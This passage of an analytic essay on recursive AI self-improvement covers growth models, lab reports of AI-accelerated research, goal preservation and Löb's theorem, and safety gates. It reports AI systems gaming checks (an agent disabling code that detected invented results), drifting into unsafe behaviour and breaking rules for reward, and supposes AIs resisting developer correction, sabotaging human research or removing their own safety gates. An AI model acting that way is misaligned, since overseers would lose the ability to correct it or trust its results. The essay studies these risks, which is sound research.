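which never exceeds 1.65, however many generations there are. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, proved a similar bound for a somewhat more complex type of model, and also avoided collapse in experiments with language models by accumulating data.

Avoiding collapse doesn't make a model better, though. To improve by training on its own output, a model needs something that separates the good from the bad. DeepSeek-R1 got better at mathematics by learning from its own attempts because an automatic check identified the correct ones. If a model solves a problem in three attempts out of ten, training on the three that pass the check makes such solutions more common. If every attempt fails, the model learns nothing from the problem until practice on easier ones enables it to solve it sometimes.

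### A simple model of growth

Even if there is no fixed limit, improvements may get harder to find. A simple model shows how much depends on this. Let A be a system's ability and R the total amount of research so far, and suppose that

A = R^r

where r measures how much the system gains from research. When r is 2, doubling the total research makes the system four times as able. When r is 0.5, it makes the system only about 1.4 times as able. Suppose also that the system does the research itself, at a speed equal to A.

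To double A, the system has to multiply R by 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last, but the system now works twice as fast. Dividing by two gives the time each doubling takes, compared with the one before:

2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^((1−r)/r)

If the first doubling takes 12 months, the model gives these results.

| r | Research needed, compared with the last doubling | Length of the first four doublings, in months |
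|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 times as much | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2 |
| 1 | Twice as much | 12, 12, 12, 12 |
| 0.5 | Four times as much | 12, 24, 48, 96 |

When r is 2, each doubling takes so much less time than the last that infinitely many would fit into 41 months. No real system could double infinitely many times, so the model must stop applying before then. When r is 0.5, the system never stops improving, but it gains only the same amount every year.

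Chalmers's induction, described in the first section, reaches superintelligence after enough generations, but it sets no limit on how long they take. With r at 0.5, the tenth doubling alone would take 512 years.

### Experiments need computers

The model assumes that a system twice as able does research twice as fast. But much AI research consists of training models to see what happens, and a system that thinks faster still has to wait for the chips to finish the training.

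To allow for this, suppose that doubling ability multiplies the speed of research by 2^s, where s is between 0 and 1. Each doubling then takes 2^(1/r − s) times as long as the last, so the doublings get shorter only if r × s is greater than 1. With r at 2, the value that produced an explosion earlier, and s at 0.4, successive doublings take 12, 12.9 and 13.8 months, so progress gradually slows.

Forecasters disagree about how much faster research staff would have to work to double the overall pace of AI progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses about five times as fast, and puts the figure in a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, at around eight. It also criticises a statement by Anthropic that seems to imply about 40. If we treat ability as how fast researchers work, and assume these ratios hold at every speed,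 each guess gives a value of s and a minimum value of r.

| Speed-up of research staff needed to double overall progress | s | r must be above |
|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 0.43 | 2.3 |
| 8 times | 0.33 | 3.0 |
| 40 times | 0.19 | 5.3 |

These thresholds may be too high, because a more capable system can also choose better experiments and waste less computing power. They also assume a fixed supply of chips. A laboratory that keeps buying chips could speed up even with a lower r, although some of the speed-up would come from the new hardware.

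If part of the work cannot go any faster, the speed of research eventually levels off. Each doubling then takes 2^(1/r) times as long as the last, so progress slows however large r is.

It is hard to measure r directly because AI ability, the number of researchers and the supply of chips have all grown at the same time, so it is unclear how much of the progress came from research. The best recent evidence comes from inside the AI laboratories, although it was not collected to measure r.

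### What AI laboratories report

Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from below 1% in February. Campbell (2026) reports the estimate in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. It comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* and relies on ratings by the company's own models. People still supervised the work that Claude led.

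Claude also seems to be getting better at deciding what to do next, which is a large part of research. The Next Web describes an internal experiment in which Anthropic compared Claude's choices with those of human researchers at difficult points in real projects. Claude's judgement matched the human's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

When AI does more of the work, research doesn't speed up by the same amount. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as they had in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, used standard economic models to estimate the effect on research. If the new code is as good and as concise as the old, all the models imply that coding agents have more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers. Others at METR disagree with this analysis.

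METR has also measured the pace of progress at Anthropic. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team studied the company's internal data for eleven weeks and interviewed about 15 employees. The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores since October 2025 have grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

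The result depends a good deal on the method. Other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggests that the lower figure may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were understated, or because the company tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

The scores of Anthropic's unreleased internal models do not fit the alternative explanation that progress jumped once, with the model Mythos, and otherwise kept to its old pace. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could fit that explanation.

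According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If so, Anthropic's progress without AI's help would be about 1.2 times its earlier pace, instead of 1.9 times. Other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

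Outsiders cannot check most of this reasoning. Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers move faster. In August, Anthropic said in the public version of its report that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version was less certain, putting the central estimate just below two and calling a higher figure plausible. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thinks those models may already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

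In an interview published on 29 November 2026, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). According to Faisal's *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (2026), AI was helping researchers design models, tune settings, generate training data and find faults. Kavukcuoglu did not claim that the process ran by itself.

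Kavukcuoglu also credited this help with speeding up the launch schedule, and Google released four Gemini 4 models in about five weeks. But AI could help a laboratory finish models sooner without making each one much better, so the number of releases is weaker evidence of faster progress than METR's benchmark scores.

### Is the process feeding on itself?

AI tools could double a laboratory's research pace once and then stop improving it, in which case progress would be faster but would not keep accelerating. In the growth model, the sign of continued feedback is that each doubling takes less time than the one before, without extra staff or chips.

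There is some evidence that doubling times have been getting shorter. The Next Web reports that the length of tasks AI can reliably complete has been doubling about every four months, down from every seven months. However, task length is not the same as ability in the growth model, and laboratories spent more on research during this period.

New training methods can also speed up progress. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found a 90% acceleration in April 2024, as large as the one METR measured at Anthropic. The 2024 acceleration roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and a greater focus on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. AI was doing much less of the research then, so an acceleration of this size doesn't by itself show that AI is driving it.

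METR's assessment comes closest to testing whether returns are falling. METR found no clear bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, which counts against a very low r. But according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so other researchers can't use it to estimate how long the acceleration might last.

### The loop runs through a laboratory

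Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reserves the term recursive self-improvement for an AI that can design and develop its own successor with full autonomy. Each round of improvement still goes through a whole organisation. Claude might suggest a change to the training method and write the code for it. Staff decide whether to try it, and the experiment uses some of the company's chips. If the change works, it goes into the next training run, which produces a new set of weights for staff to test.

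This loop is good evidence that AI can help build better AI. It is weak evidence for the fifth step, in which a better self-model leads to the next improvement, because a laboratory can speed up without a self-model.

It is also unclear whether self-models improve as models become more capable. The most capable Claude models were the best at detecting injected concepts, but the newer and larger models that Barkan and colleagues tested were generally no better at predicting which tasks they would fail.

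When Claude works on its successor, it can use the same code, experiment logs and test results as Anthropic's engineers. Claude would probably be about as useful to a rival laboratory that gave it the equivalent files for a different model.

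## Would a self-modifying system keep its goals?

A system that modifies itself can change its goals as well as its abilities. In this section, a goal is an outcome that a system's choices reliably favour, whether or not the system feels anything about it. Most of the tests in earlier sections measured ability, so they wouldn't show whether a more capable successor had kept the same goals.

### Judging a change by present goals

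The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) that advanced AI systems of any design will tend to protect their goals unless their designers counteract the tendency. An agent can only evaluate a change to itself by the goals it has now. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009) gives the example of an agent that loves books and could acquire the goal of burning them. The agent would count each fire as a success after the change, but it still loves books when it decides whether to change, so it counts the fires as losses.

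Let U measure how good an outcome is by the agent's present goal, and let V be some other goal. If two successors are equally able, then usually

expected U from a successor that pursues U > expected U from a successor that pursues V

so the agent will choose the first. A faster algorithm improves everything the agent does later, while a slight change of goal can spoil everything it does later. Omohundro therefore expects such agents to study themselves in detail before changing anything, and to write out goals that their programmers had left implicit. This gives the self-model a second use, which is to predict which changes would alter the agent's goals.

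An agent that prefers to keep its goal should still risk losing it if the expected gain is large enough. Suppose the agent expects to save 100,000 books as it is, and an upgrade would let it save 300,000 if its goal survived and none if it didn't. The upgrade is worth taking whenever the goal has more than a one-in-three chance of surviving, so the agent should accept even a 60% risk that it will end up burning books instead.

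Omohundro also lists three exceptions. A goal might refer to itself, as when an agent aims to have the number zero stored in place of its goal. A goal might take up so much memory that the agent benefits from deleting unused parts. An agent might adopt a desire for revenge and show it to its rivals, because a credible threat can deter an attack.

### Does a rational agent have to keep its goals?

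Omohundro assumes that the agent has consistent preferences about the future. Many systems don't, but he thinks self-improvement will tend to make their preferences consistent. For example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis could keep paying to travel in circles. An agent that noticed such a cycle in its own preferences would have a reason to remove it.

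In *Instrumental Convergence?*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to test the argument, asking what agents with randomly selected desires would tend to choose. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), Gallow found a bias towards preserving desires, but no guarantee that agents would preserve them.

*A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, a 2025 philosophy paper, goes further and denies that rationality requires agents to preserve their goals. An agent is irrational in the relevant sense if it has a goal but doesn't take the necessary means to it. A book lover who has become a book burner no longer has the goal of saving books, so they aren't failing to pursue a goal they have. The paper allows that an agent might have a moral reason not to become a book burner, but the usual argument for goal preservation doesn't rely on moral reasons.

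One reply is that the agent makes the mistake earlier, when it still loves books but makes a choice that it expects to destroy them. This works for an agent that judges each choice by its effects on the whole future, but not for one that cares only about its next step. So we should expect goal preservation mainly in systems that plan far ahead for lasting results, and it is unclear how well this describes today's language models.

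### Wanting to keep a goal and managing to

An agent that tries to preserve its goals could still fail. If its goals are spread across billions of weights, it can't copy them into a successor the way it would copy a line of code. It also can't work out everything a more capable successor will do, because if it could, it would already be as capable as the successor.

Small errors can also add up unnoticed. Suppose each version of an agent decides one case in a hundred differently from the version before, and the changes never overlap. Each version looks almost identical to its predecessor, but the fiftieth successor decides half of all cases differently from the original. Omohundro's argument doesn't rule this out, because each version judges the next by its own goals, including any errors it has inherited, and so has as much reason to defend a mistaken goal as the original agent had to defend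 the correct one.

One possible remedy is proof, but the Gödel machine's proofs have to cover whatever its successors do later. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied this requirement in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013). An agent "tiles" if it approves of successors that make decisions by the same standard, as identical tiles can cover a floor. According to the reference page *Tiling Agents*, such an agent trusts its successors if it can prove that whatever they conclude will be true. A theorem by the logician Martin Löb makes such proofs surprisingly hard to get.

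### Löb's theorem

Let T be a consistent set of axioms and rules that includes basic arithmetic, and write □P for "T proves P". One might expect T to be able to prove □P → P for every statement P, which would mean that anything T proves is true. Löb's theorem rules this out:

if T proves □P → P, then T proves P

So T can vouch for its own proofs of a statement only if it can already prove that statement.

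The proof uses a statement S that refers to itself, much as a quine contains its own text. S is the statement "if T proves S, then P". Assume T proves □P → P.

1. If T proves S, it can also prove that it has done so, by checking the proof. Together, these two results give P. T can follow this reasoning itself, so it proves □S → □P.
2. T also proves □P → P, by assumption. Combining the two, T proves □S → P.
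3. But □S → P is what S states, so T has proved S.
4. T can check that proof too, so it proves □S. By step 2, it then proves P.

If P is the false statement 0 = 1, the theorem shows that any system able to prove that all its own proofs are sound would also prove that 0 = 1, and would therefore be inconsistent.

### Why the agent can't trust its successor

Suppose an agent runs a chemical plant and takes an action only after proving in T that the action is safe. It is considering whether to hand control to a faster successor that uses the same axioms and follows the same rule.

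1. The agent knows that if the successor takes an action b, the successor will have proved in T that b is safe. In symbols, □safe(b).
2. To conclude that b really is safe, the agent needs □safe(b) → safe(b).
3. The agent can't tell in advance which actions the successor will take, since the successor will find proofs that the agent hasn't thought of. It therefore needs step 2 to hold for every possible b.
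4. By Löb's theorem, T proves step 2 for a particular b only if T proves that b is safe. To have it for every b, T would have to prove that every action is safe, including opening all the valves at once.

The agent therefore can't approve the successor by this route, even though the successor is just as careful. The agent could approve a successor limited to a short list of actions it has already proved safe, but then it wouldn't benefit from the successor's better reasoning. This difficulty is called the Löbian obstacle. It also affects an agent that never changes itself, because the agent's plans may depend on decisions it will make later, and it can't prove in general that its later proofs will be right.

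### Ways round the obstacle

One solution is to give each successor a weaker set of axioms than its parent. Let T₁ be T plus the assumption that everything T proves is true, let T₂ be T₁ plus the same assumption about T₁, and so on. An agent that uses T₅ can trust a successor that uses T₄, which can trust one that uses T₃. But an agent that uses T can't approve any successor, so the chain ends after five successors. Starting from a higher-numbered theory makes the chain longer but still finite, as in Alexander's theorem about chains of trusted machines. Each successor can prove less than its parent, though it can still be faster.

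Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also described more complicated systems of axioms that don't run down in this way. These have other drawbacks, partly because an agent can trust its successors too much. Suppose an agent has to press a button at some point, but it doesn't matter when. It proves that if it waits, its successor will either press the button or prove that a later successor will. It therefore waits, as does every successor, and none of them ever presses the button. Yudkowsky called this the procrastination paradox.

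Another approach replaces proof with probability. In *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic* (2013), Paul Christiano and colleagues showed that a system can assign a probability, p, to every statement in such a way that

if a < p(P) < b, then p("a < p(P) < b") = 1

For example, a system that gives a statement a probability of 0.7 can be certain that this probability lies between 0.699 and 0.701, but not that it is exactly 0.7. This slight vagueness is enough to avoid the contradiction, but it means the system never knows its own beliefs exactly. The proof shows that such probabilities exist but doesn't give a program that calculates them. A later method called logical induction is computable and comes to trust its own future estimates, but it is far too slow to use.

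### Does this matter for systems that don't use proofs?

No current AI system decides what to do by proving theorems about its actions. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, relies on tests, so Löb's theorem doesn't stop it from modifying itself. Critics of tiling research pointed out that there are countless ways to build an AI, and a result about one idealised design is unlikely to apply to whichever design succeeds.

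Yudkowsky replied that research on a hard problem has to start with some precise model, even a wrong one, because a precise model lets researchers say exactly what fails. The 2013 paper acknowledged that its methods don't carry over directly to agents that reason with probabilities.

A better reply, I think most readers would find, concerns reliability.

An agent that makes a long series of changes to itself needs each one to be very safe. If every change has a one-in-a-thousand chance of altering its goals, a thousand changes have a 63% chance of altering them at least once. To keep the total risk over a million changes below 1%, the risk from each has to be below about one in 100 million. Showing this by testing would take around 300 million tests without a failure, whereas a single proof could cover every case its axioms describe.

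This calculation assumes that nobody notices a bad change and reverses it. If people can do that, a much higher risk per change is acceptable. Löb's theorem is therefore most relevant to a system that must judge its successors itself, with nobody outside to correct it.

### Would an AI fear its own successor?

If keeping its goals is so difficult, a capable AI might decide not to improve itself. The legal scholar Peter Salib makes this case in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024). People worry that a more capable AI could have different goals from theirs and the power to pursue them. Salib argues that an AI has the same reason to avoid creating a more capable successor. His argument is about how a goal-seeking system would act, and doesn't imply that the AI has feelings.

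Salib imagines an AI that makes paper clips and aims to build a better paper-clip maker. It might train the successor with the same formula that scored its own performance in training. But such a formula normally gives a system credit only for the clips it makes itself. The successor would then be a stronger competitor, using metal for its own clips that the first AI needs.

The first AI may object to the result even if both AIs share a single score, or if it retrains itself and so becomes the second AI. What it learned to pursue may not be what the formula rewards. Salib cites an experiment in which an AI earned rewards for opening chests with keys. During training there were always more chests than keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When the experimenters provided twice as many keys as chests, the AI kept collecting keys it couldn't use. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation.

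Similarly, the first AI may have learned to value bending metal into clips because bending earned it rewards. Its successor might discover that casting clips in a mould is faster, and learn to value casting. The successor would score higher on the training formula, but the first AI would consider the metal wasted. The first AI can't easily pass on its goal of bending, because that goal is spread through its weights and nobody, including the AI, knows how to read it there.

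Copies do not need retraining, and Shulman thought their shared motives would make them easier to trust. Salib is less sure, because copies can have conflicting goals. If an AI's goal is "maximise the metal that I bend", "I" refers to a different machine in each copy, so the copies compete.

### Three abilities and their order

Salib argues that whether an AI would hold back from improving itself depends on the order in which it acquires three abilities: improving itself, recognising the risk in doing so, and aligning a successor, which means giving the successor the goals the AI wants it to have. This table shows what Salib expects for each order.

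| Order of the abilities | What the AI does | Initial estimate of danger |
|---|---|---|
| Improve, recognise risk, align | Improves for a while, then stops until it can align successors | Moderate |
| Improve, align, recognise risk | Improves without stopping | High |
| Recognise risk, improve, align | Waits until it can align successors | Low |
| Recognise risk, align, improve | Waits until it has both other abilities | Low |
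| Align first, then the others in either order | Improves as soon as it can | High |

Salib thinks the third order is by far the most likely, because each ability seems to require more than the one before. To recognise the risk, an AI has to understand that it has goals and that a stronger system might have different ones. To improve itself, it also needs to be good at AI research. Alignment should come last, because there seem to be many more ways to build a capable AI than to build one with chosen goals. If alignment turned out to be easy, people would probably solve it first, which would also be good news.

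From this, Salib predicted that progress would level off once AI reached roughly human ability, at least if the AIs could influence it. *If Alignment is Hard, then so is Self-Improvement* independently reaches a similar conclusion, arguing that a misaligned AI can improve itself quickly only if it can solve alignment.

So far, recognising the risk has not stopped models from helping to build their successors. Salib notes that GPT-4 could already explain the argument, and Claude now does a large share of the research that produces its successors. Salib's argument is about systems that act for goals of their own, so this doesn't refute it. Claude may have no lasting goal that a successor would threaten, or it may share its developers' aim of building a better model. The argument therefore gives little reason to expect a slowdown in the kind of self-improvement that laboratories now practise.

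### Reasons to go ahead anyway

Even an AI with goals of its own might not care whether they last. An agent asked to speed up a piece of code will check that the new code is fast and correct, but it is unlikely to consider whether the code will help train a rival. If some AIs guard their goals and others don't, the ones that don't will build successors first.

An AI's goal might also be simple enough to pass on to a successor. If the goal is to raise the balance of a particular bank account, the AI can write that into the successor's instructions. Salib would reply that the successor's behaviour also depends on what its weights have learned. This objection is weaker when the successor uses the same weights with a better scaffold, as in the Darwin Gödel Machine.

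Competition could also override caution. An AI that expects a rival to overtake it, or people to shut it down, may prefer a risky upgrade to certain defeat. Salib suggests that AIs could agree not to improve themselves, since they might be able to read one another's code and there may be only a few of them at first. They might also sabotage human research to stop people from building stronger systems. But such an agreement works only if every AI keeps it. If 20 AIs each have a 95% chance of holding back, the chance that all of them do is 36%.

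Many improvements look fairly safe. An AI could buy faster chips, add a calculator or a search engine, or run copies that delete themselves after an hour. It could make small changes, test each one and keep backups. Salib replies that a large increase in speed alone might change a system's priorities, as it would for a person who suddenly thought a thousand times faster than everyone else. Backups help only if someone is willing to restore them, and a successor with new goals would have a reason not to.

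These objections seem to undermine the prediction of a general halt. The book-loving agent's calculation also counts against it, since even an agent that cares about its goals should accept a considerable risk of losing them if the upgrade is large enough. Salib's argument better supports a narrower claim, that a far-sighted AI would prefer upgrades that don't change its learned goals.

### Could a system repair bad values?

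*Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that an AI will fix only what it currently regards as a flaw. An AI that doesn't care about human welfare probably doesn't want to start caring about it. Some people hope that an AI will correct its bad values as it becomes more intelligent, much as people often become kinder when they grow wiser, but a serial killer who becomes more intelligent and disciplined may just become more dangerous.

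The damaged robots could detect from their sensors that their self-models were wrong, but an AI has no similar way to detect that its values are bad if it judges them by those same values. It could compare its decisions with old records, find that its goals had changed, and restore the earlier ones. But this would preserve bad goals as well as good ones. If developers retrained the AI to remove a harmful goal, it might treat their correction as damage and try to undo it.

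Yudkowsky and Soares say that reflection could also destroy good values. An AI that began with something like human curiosity might decide that coldly calculating what information is worth would be more efficient, and replace its curiosity with that calculation. People settle their inner conflicts partly with motives such as sympathy, but Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI would use whatever strange drives its training had left it.

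Their argument is convincing for an AI whose values have nothing in common with ours. It is less clear how well it applies to language models, which learn from human writing and which developers train to be honest and helpful. If a model places some value on honesty or on being open to correction by people, and finds from its logs that it often exaggerates its results, it has a reason of its own to correct the exaggeration. So an AI could use some of its values to correct others. Whether this ends well depends on how good its initial values are and which ones take priority when they conflict.

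### Drift in agents that learn from experience

Researchers have begun to test whether self-improving agents keep the behaviour their developers gave them. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) studied agents that changed their weights, memory, tools or workflow, and found that safety got worse in all four cases.

One test of changes to the weights used models that had set themselves programming problems and then trained on their own solutions. Every model tested became less safe, although the training material contained nothing openly harmful. In a repeat of the training, with two models tested every ten steps, safety declined gradually. Another agent, which learned to operate a computer by practising tasks it had failed, stopped refusing harmful instructions and no longer avoided fraudulent websites.

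Behaviour also changed when the weights stayed the same. A coding agent based on a large Qwen model spent three rounds solving software problems and noting which strategies had worked. Its refusal rate for harmful code requests fell from 99.4% before this to 54.4% with its notes available. This weakens the idea that an agent can protect its goals by changing only its scaffold and not its weights.

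In a simulated customer-service job, the agent behaved well for 50 rounds and then changed suddenly. It gave a refund to a customer who had no good claim to one, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds lead to high ratings. By round 60 its safety had fallen sharply. In a related test, Shao and colleagues wrote memories of past successes for seven leading models and gave each model a new case in which the old approach would do harm. One model, which had memories of patients who liked being reassured, advised a patient with a gunshot wound to breathe deeply. The models made unsafe choices most of the time when they had the memories, and never without them. Telling them to treat the memories only as a reference cut the average rate of unsafe choices from 71.8% to 51.4%.

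*Alignment Tipping Process* (2025) reports a similar decline in agents that learned from rewards and from one another. Models that initially followed their developers' rules broke them more often when doing so earned higher rewards, and the rule-breaking spread through groups, much like the cheating in Vaid's experiments.

None of these agents was trying to preserve its goals. They kept whatever changes improved their results, and nothing in the process checked whether they still refused harmful requests. The experiments therefore don't contradict Omohundro, whose argument is about agents that judge changes by their own goals, but they do show that today's self-improving agents don't reliably judge changes that way by default. The experiments also measured behavior rather than goals. An agent that gives too many refunds, for example, may still be trying to satisfy customers.

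Measuring the goals themselves is harder. *SAHOO* (2026) proposes a "Goal Drift Index" that combines several statistical measures of how a model's output changes from one cycle of self-improvement to the next. Some of these changes, such as different vocabulary or formatting, could occur even if the model's goals stayed the same.

Newer models seem better at sticking to a goal. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) tested recent models in a simulated stock-trading job and found that most kept their original objective even under deliberate pressure to abandon it. But when they started from the record of a weaker agent that had already strayed, they often continued in the same direction. Only GPT-5.1 consistently resisted. A model's general tendency to put its developer's instructions ahead of a user's did not reliably predict whether it would resist. A self-improving agent usually leaves its successor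 logs and notes to learn from, and even a more capable successor could pick up the agent's drift from them.

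## What safeguards does self-modification need, and is a self-model itself a risk?

The drift experiments had no check on whether each change made an agent less safe. A safety gate provides this check by accepting or rejecting each change a system proposes to make to itself. The gate might be a set of tests, another AI model, a proof checker or a person.

### How a gate's errors add up

A small error rate adds up over many changes, just as small risks to a system's goals do. If a gate that screens changes wrongly accepts 0.1% of unsafe ones and its errors are independent, 1,000 unsafe proposals give a 63% chance that at least one gets through. If only one proposal in 20 is unsafe, the system reaches the same risk after about 20,000 proposals. The errors may not be independent, though. A gate that misses a certain kind of unsafe change will keep letting that kind through, and a system that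 searches for changes the gate accepts may well find one.

Making the gate stricter over time can limit the total risk. If its error rate is 0.1% for the first change and 0.1%/n² for the nth, the rates add up to about 0.16%, however long the system continues. But a stricter gate also rejects more good changes, so the system might stop improving.

Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, asks when a gate can avoid this. For the nth proposed change, let δₙ be the probability that the gate accepts it if it is unsafe, and tₙ the probability that the gate accepts it if it is safe. Scrivens sets two conditions:

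δ₁ + δ₂ + δ₃ + … is finite

t₁ + t₂ + t₃ + … is infinite

The first condition gives the system some chance of never adopting an unsafe change. The second lets it keep adopting safe changes indefinitely. A gate that rejects every change meets only the first condition, and a gate that accepts every change meets only the second.

The main theorem covers gates that work as classifiers. A classifier measures a few features of each change and accepts the change if the measurements look safe enough. The theorem assumes that safe and unsafe changes overlap, so that any measurements a safe change produces could also come from an unsafe one. Scrivens shows that in this case

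tₙ ≤ C × δₙ^β

where β is between 0 and 1, and C depends on β and on how different safe and unsafe changes look. Suppose the error rate δₙ falls in proportion to 1/n². If the two kinds of change are similar enough for the formula to hold with β = 0.75, then tₙ is at most a constant times 1/n^1.5, and those numbers have a finite sum. The system will therefore almost certainly stop improving at some point. A similar argument works whenever δₙ falls at least as fast as 1/n^p, for any p above 1.

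The theorem has an exception for error rates that fall more slowly but still have a finite sum, such as 1/(n ln² n). The best possible classifier can then meet both conditions in principle, although the number of improvements it accepts grows extremely slowly.

### How much depends on the tests

No real system will make infinitely many changes, so Scrivens also calculates what a classifier can achieve in a fixed number of steps. Suppose the gate gives each change a score, and the scores of safe and unsafe changes form two bell curves of equal width. Let Δ be the distance between their averages, measured in standard deviations. The best possible classifier then accepts safe changes at the rate

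t = Φ(Φ⁻¹(δ) + Δ)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x.

With a million proposals, a one-in-a-million chance of accepting each unsafe proposal, and Δ equal to 1, the classifier would accept only about 87 changes even if every proposal were safe. Scrivens compares this with about 500,000 for a gate that uses proofs and accepts half of all safe changes. If all million proposals were unsafe, the classifier would still have a 63% chance of accepting at least one.

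The figure of 87 depends heavily on Δ. If better tests raised Δ to 5, the formula would give about 600,000 accepted changes. Scrivens reports Δ values below 0.1 in three systems, for which the formula gives one or two accepted changes. Improving the tests could therefore help far more than adjusting how strictly the gate applies them.

This also suggests a way around the theorem. The theorem assumes that the mix of safe and unsafe changes stays the same over time. Scrivens's extension lets the mix change but still limits how different safe and unsafe changes can look. A system that kept developing better tests could exceed that limit. But its changes might also become harder to judge as it became more capable, and it is unclear whether its tests would improve faster.

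### Gates that use proofs

Scrivens's alternative is a verifier, which accepts a change only after proving it safe. If the proofs are sound, δₙ is zero for every change. The verifier can reject some safe changes because it can't prove them safe and still meet both conditions, as long as it keeps accepting a fixed share of safe changes.

The simplest version doesn't need a new proof for each change. Suppose we know that a robot arm's current settings keep it at least 6 centimetres from a wall, and that changing the settings by one unit moves its path by at most 3 centimetres. Any change of less than 2 units must then be safe. In general, the largest permitted change is

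r = m / L

where m is the safety margin and L is the most that behaviour can shift per unit of change. The gate only has to measure the size of each proposal.

Scrivens tried this on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019 with 124 million weights. The proposed changes affected 147,456 numbers added to adjust the model's behaviour. The gate accepted 35.2% of the safe changes and none of the unsafe ones, but the guarantee that it would reject unsafe changes relied on an estimate of L. Scrivens could give an unconditional guarantee only for changes to at most 17,408 numbers.

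Someone also has to define "unsafe" as a boundary whose distance can be measured. This is possible for a wall, but nobody has such a definition for misleading advice or a harmful change of goals. Scrivens's conditions count accepted changes but not how much each one helps. If a system can only move within 2 units of its original settings, it could make endless small adjustments and still not get much better. To go further, it would need to prove that a new starting point was safe.

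### Rules that a system can rewrite

A gate gives little protection if the system can change it. Suppose an agent's code contains a rule against sending files outside the company and a gate that rejects any change to that rule. If the agent can edit all its code, it can remove the gate in one change and the rule in the next. A second gate to protect the first would only add another step.

The completeness theorem of Zhang and colleagues implies that a program above their introspection threshold can change any part of its code, so no rule in that code is guaranteed to last. The theorem doesn't show that a particular program will ever remove a rule. A program that judges its changes well may keep a rule indefinitely, but only by continuing to reject changes that would remove it.

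People have to enforce a limit from outside the program to make it hold whatever the program does. A separate computer could control the company's network connection and refuse to send the files. Developers could keep the gate on a machine that the agent can't write to, or require a person's approval before a new version starts. They could also cap the agent's electricity or number of chips. In one case from the Darwin Gödel Machine experiments, this separation was missing, and an agent improved its score by disabling code meant to detect invented results.

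Limits outside the agent can also fail, since a capable agent might find a security flaw in the separate computer or persuade the person to approve a bad change. Still, developers can inspect and repair that computer without predicting every version of the agent's code.

### Improvement without self-modification

A system that cannot edit itself can still become more effective. It could build a more capable system and hand over its work, or it could improve its surroundings by writing better tools or obtaining faster computers.

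The blog post *Recursive Self-Improvement* describes two cases in which a model's weights stayed fixed while the software around it improved. The makers of the coding agent Cline raised Claude Opus 4.5's score on Terminal Bench, a set of command-line tasks, from 47% to 57% by examining its failures, changing one part of the software at a time, and retesting. A few months later, an agent followed the same method for 17 hours, using about $50 of computing, and raised another model, Kimi K3, from 69 to 79 tasks out of 89. The new software was better at retrying failed steps and detecting when the model was stuck in a loop. The post calls this bounded self-improvement, since there was no evidence that the updated system had become better at finding its next change.

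A ban on changing the weights would have allowed both improvements. A ban that also covered the scaffold would still let an agent write a second agent without these restrictions. To close this gap, developers would need to control whether the agent can start other AI systems, give them access to its accounts, or obtain more computing power. Any system that takes over the agent's work would also need to pass the same safety gate.

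### Could we build an AI without a self-model?

A more drastic safeguard would be to build an AI that doesn't know it exists. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes proposed this in *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* (2019), which he describes as preliminary brainstorming. His oracle, an AI that only answers questions, would learn to predict missing parts of a large body of data, such as the internet, and would build a model of the world in which nothing is marked as the oracle.

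If the oracle ran on a supercomputer in Mexico, it might learn from the news that an AI project was using that computer, but it would not conclude that it was that project. Similarly, Cyc's knowledge base included the existence of something called Cyc, but not the fact that the system itself was Cyc.

To find a cure for cancer, users would ask the oracle for the least improbable scenario in which someone discovers a cure within ten years. They would then test the treatment themselves. Byrnes argues that the oracle would not manipulate people, copy itself or try to preserve itself, because it would not know that it was a machine whose answers affect the world.

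The oracle could still help with self-improvement. Byrnes suggests giving it a third-person description of itself and asking how scientists might improve that kind of system. People would then decide which changes to make. Claude's work on its successors may require little more self-knowledge than such a description provides.

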